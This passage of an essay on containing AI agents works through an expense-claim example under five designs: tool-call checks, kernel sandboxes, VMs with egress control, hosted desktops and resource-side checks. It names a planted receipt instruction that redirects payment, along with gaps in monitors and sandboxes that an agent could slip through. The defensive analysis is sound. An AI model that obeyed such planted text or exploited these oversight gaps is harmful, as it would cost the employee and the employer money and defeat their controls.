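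*ACRFence* (2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to send $500 to Bob, the agent makes the transfer, and the system then returns to a checkpoint from before the payment. The checkpoint and the bank both work correctly, but when the agent tries again, the model generates a different reference number, so the bank treats the request as a new transaction and Bob receives $1,000 in total. An ordinary program would be more likely to repeat the same number, which the bank could recognise as a duplicate.

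For actions outside the machine, a system can pair each step with a compensating action, such as a refund for a payment, and carry these out in reverse order if the task fails. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reviews such systems and notes that one of them, Planarian, assumes that the compensating actions exist and succeed. A refund may fail, for example, because the recipient has already spent the money. *POLAR* works out the recovery steps before the agent acts, so a reviewer can inspect them when deciding whether to approve the action. This seems better than discovering after a failure that the action can't be undone.

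Recovery also depends on mediation, because nobody can undo an action they don't know about. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a method, supported by machine-checked proofs, for deciding whether it is safe to return to a checkpoint. The method needs a complete record of what the agent did, so its answer may be wrong if the agent acted through a path that wasn't recorded.

Some losses are permanent even with a perfect record of what happened. Lampson points out that recovery helps when someone damages data or disrupts a service, but not when they disclose a secret. A company can replace a stolen password, but it can't take back a customer list that a competitor has seen. A monitor therefore has to decide whether to allow such a disclosure before the information leaves. Hempel and colleagues' monitor, Kairos, holds doubtful actions and postpones the decision until that point, but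 each hold reduces the agent's usefulness further. On open-ended tasks under attack, runs that continued past one held action kept 90 per cent of their usefulness, and runs that continued past two or more kept 62 per cent.

### An expense claim under five designs

Suppose an employee asks an agent to read a folder of receipts and file an expense claim in the employer's system. The agent has to open the receipts, add up the amounts, fill in a form, attach the receipts and submit the claim. It could get an amount wrong, read the tax returns in the next folder, or send the receipts to the wrong place. One of the receipts could contain a planted instruction to change the bank account that receives the payment.

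**Tool-call checks** are the easiest to add. A check can compare the final call with the employee's request and refuse a change of bank account that the employee never mentioned. Auto mode's reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but Anthropic removes the contents of files so that planted text can't influence the model. It therefore couldn't tell whether a claim for $480 matches the receipts. It also doesn't review ordinary file reads, so it wouldn't stop the agent's file tool from opening a tax return.

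**A kernel-enforced sandbox** can limit the agent, and any script it writes, to the receipts folder and a few network destinations. The agent then can't access the tax returns, but the sandbox can't check whether the claim is correct. Anthropic describes sandboxes as safe but demanding to maintain, because the user has to configure each new capability.

**A virtual machine with egress control** provides a stronger boundary around the same task. The employee shares the receipts folder as read-only, and the proxy allows connections to the expense system and to the model's provider if the model is hosted. The virtual machine uses some of the computer's memory and takes time to start.

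**A remote desktop hosted by the employer** moves the work off the laptop. Merikan (2026), in *You better put your Agent in a Sandbox*, considers a separate physical computer the most secure kind of isolation, but costly and hard to maintain. A hosted desktop provides a similar separation without a second computer to look after. In Windows 365 for Agents, Microsoft supplies virtual Windows computers that agents check out for a task and return afterwards. Microsoft's *Windows 365 for Agents* (2026) explains that they run in the company's own cloud subscription. A session has five phases:

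1. **Prepare.** An administrator sets up a pool of computers and decides which agents may use it.
2. **Acquire.** The agent's software requests a computer, and the service reserves one.
3. **Connect.** The agent gets an authenticated channel to the computer. A person can have a second channel to watch the screen or share control.
4. **Act.** The agent looks at the screen, clicks, types and runs commands. Microsoft says the platform mediates and records every action.
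5. **Release.** The service closes the channels and resets the computer for its next user.

The reset works like the one for Lampson's red machine. It removes anything the agent left behind, including unsaved work, but it can't withdraw a claim the agent has submitted. In the United States, Microsoft charges 40 cents an hour and rounds up to a full hour, so a single claim that takes five minutes would cost 40 cents. Keeping a computer always available adds $5 a month.

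Amazon's version became generally available in June 2026. According to AWS's *Announcing general availability of Amazon WorkSpaces for AI agents* (2026), operators can watch an agent live and revoke its access during a session. The agent can use an identity from the company's existing directory, so the company's access rules and audit records cover it as they do employees.

An agent that uses a hosted desktop may still run on the employee's laptop. AWS's *Amazon WorkSpaces for AI agents FAQs* describes a service to which customers bring their own agent and model. If the harness runs on the laptop, the agent may be able to reach both the hosted desktop and the local files. To keep the tax returns out of reach, the employer also has to run the harness off the laptop, and the employee has to upload only the receipts.

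**Checks at the resource** take place in the expense system, which can require a login, reject a receipt that someone has already claimed, limit the amount, and ask the employee to confirm a new bank account. It can also require a manager's approval, and Lampson uses rules about who may approve expense reports as an example of a security policy. These checks would also catch the kind of duplicate that a checkpoint can cause, if the system compares the receipts themselves and not only a reference number. They do not affect what the agent reads on the laptop or sends elsewhere.

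The table compares the designs, assuming that each works as intended. The entries are judgements about this task, not measurements.

| Design | Paths covered | Whom it resists | Ease of verification | What overseers see | Cost to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-call checks | Calls that the harness submits for checking | A mistaken or misled agent that can't change the harness | Easy for fixed rules, hard if a model decides | The request, the tools and the amount claimed | Short delays and some false alarms |
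| Kernel-enforced sandbox | Files and connections used by any program inside | The agent and its scripts, but not the laptop's owner | Short rules, but a large kernel | File names and destinations | Setup and maintenance |
| Virtual machine with egress control | Everything that leaves the virtual machine | The agent, even with administrator rights inside, but not the owner | Few exits to test, but the hypervisor and proxy must work | Shared files and destinations, but little of the activity inside | Memory, start-up time and sharing files |
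| Remote desktop hosted by the employer | Work on the hosted desktop, but nothing on the laptop | The agent and the employee, but not the employer or cloud provider | The employer can test its settings but has to trust the provider's platform | The screen and a record of actions, live | Uploading files and less privacy |
| Checks at the resource | Every claim, from any device | The agent, the laptop's owner, and outsiders without a valid login | Easy for limits and duplicates, harder for whether an expense was justified | The claim and its receipts | Confirmations and waiting for approval |

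### Combining the designs

For this task, combining checks in the expense system with a virtual machine that has egress control closes most of the gaps either would leave on its own. The virtual machine keeps the agent away from other files and limits where the receipts can go. The checks protect the employer's money even if the agent escapes the virtual machine. On a laptop with little memory, a good kernel-enforced sandbox could replace the virtual machine, though it would isolate the agent less well.

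Neither would detect a $48 taxi fare entered as $84 if both amounts are within the limit. The employee could catch this by comparing the finished claim with the receipts before the agent submits it. One review of the whole claim is likely to work better than a prompt for each file. Anthropic found that Claude Code users rejected 39 per cent of plans but only 3 per cent of permission requests. Part of the difference may be that plans give people more to disagree with, but it suggests that people examine a proposal when it is substantial enough to think about.

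Separate checks can still miss a problem if none of them has enough context. Tallam proposes making one decision based on the full history of the task and enforcing it through network, identity, device and data controls. An action would proceed only if every relevant control confirmed that it had applied the decision. In the expense claim example, the expense system could then take account of an unexpected file the agent had opened on the laptop. Tallam tested the program that makes the decisions, but not a complete system with a live agent.

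How well the combination works depends on the kind of agent the employee uses. With a local harness and a hosted model, it works if the whole harness runs inside the virtual machine. An employer can require this if it manages the laptop and withholds administrator rights, but on a personal laptop the employee has to choose it. The receipts still go to the model's provider, so tool-call checks are worth adding, and the provider can apply some of them itself.

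A willing employee can run a tighter version with an open-weight model on their own hardware, because the virtual machine then needs to connect only to the expense system. An employee who doesn't want these restrictions can remove the virtual machine, leaving only the expense system's checks. The employer could accept agents' expense claims only from its hosted desktops, but an agent using the employee's ordinary login on the laptop might be mistaken for the employee. None of this protects strangers from an agent that doesn't need the employer's services.

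An assistant built into the operating system fits the combination only if it runs as a separate user or inside a virtual machine, not as a system service that reads the screen from outside. Filing the expense claim from a hosted desktop keeps the laptop's other files away from an assistant that runs only on that desktop. But with Windows 365, Microsoft supplies both the operating system and the platform that records the session, so using the hosted desktop adds no independent check on Microsoft. The expense system remains independent if another company runs it, but it receives only the claim.
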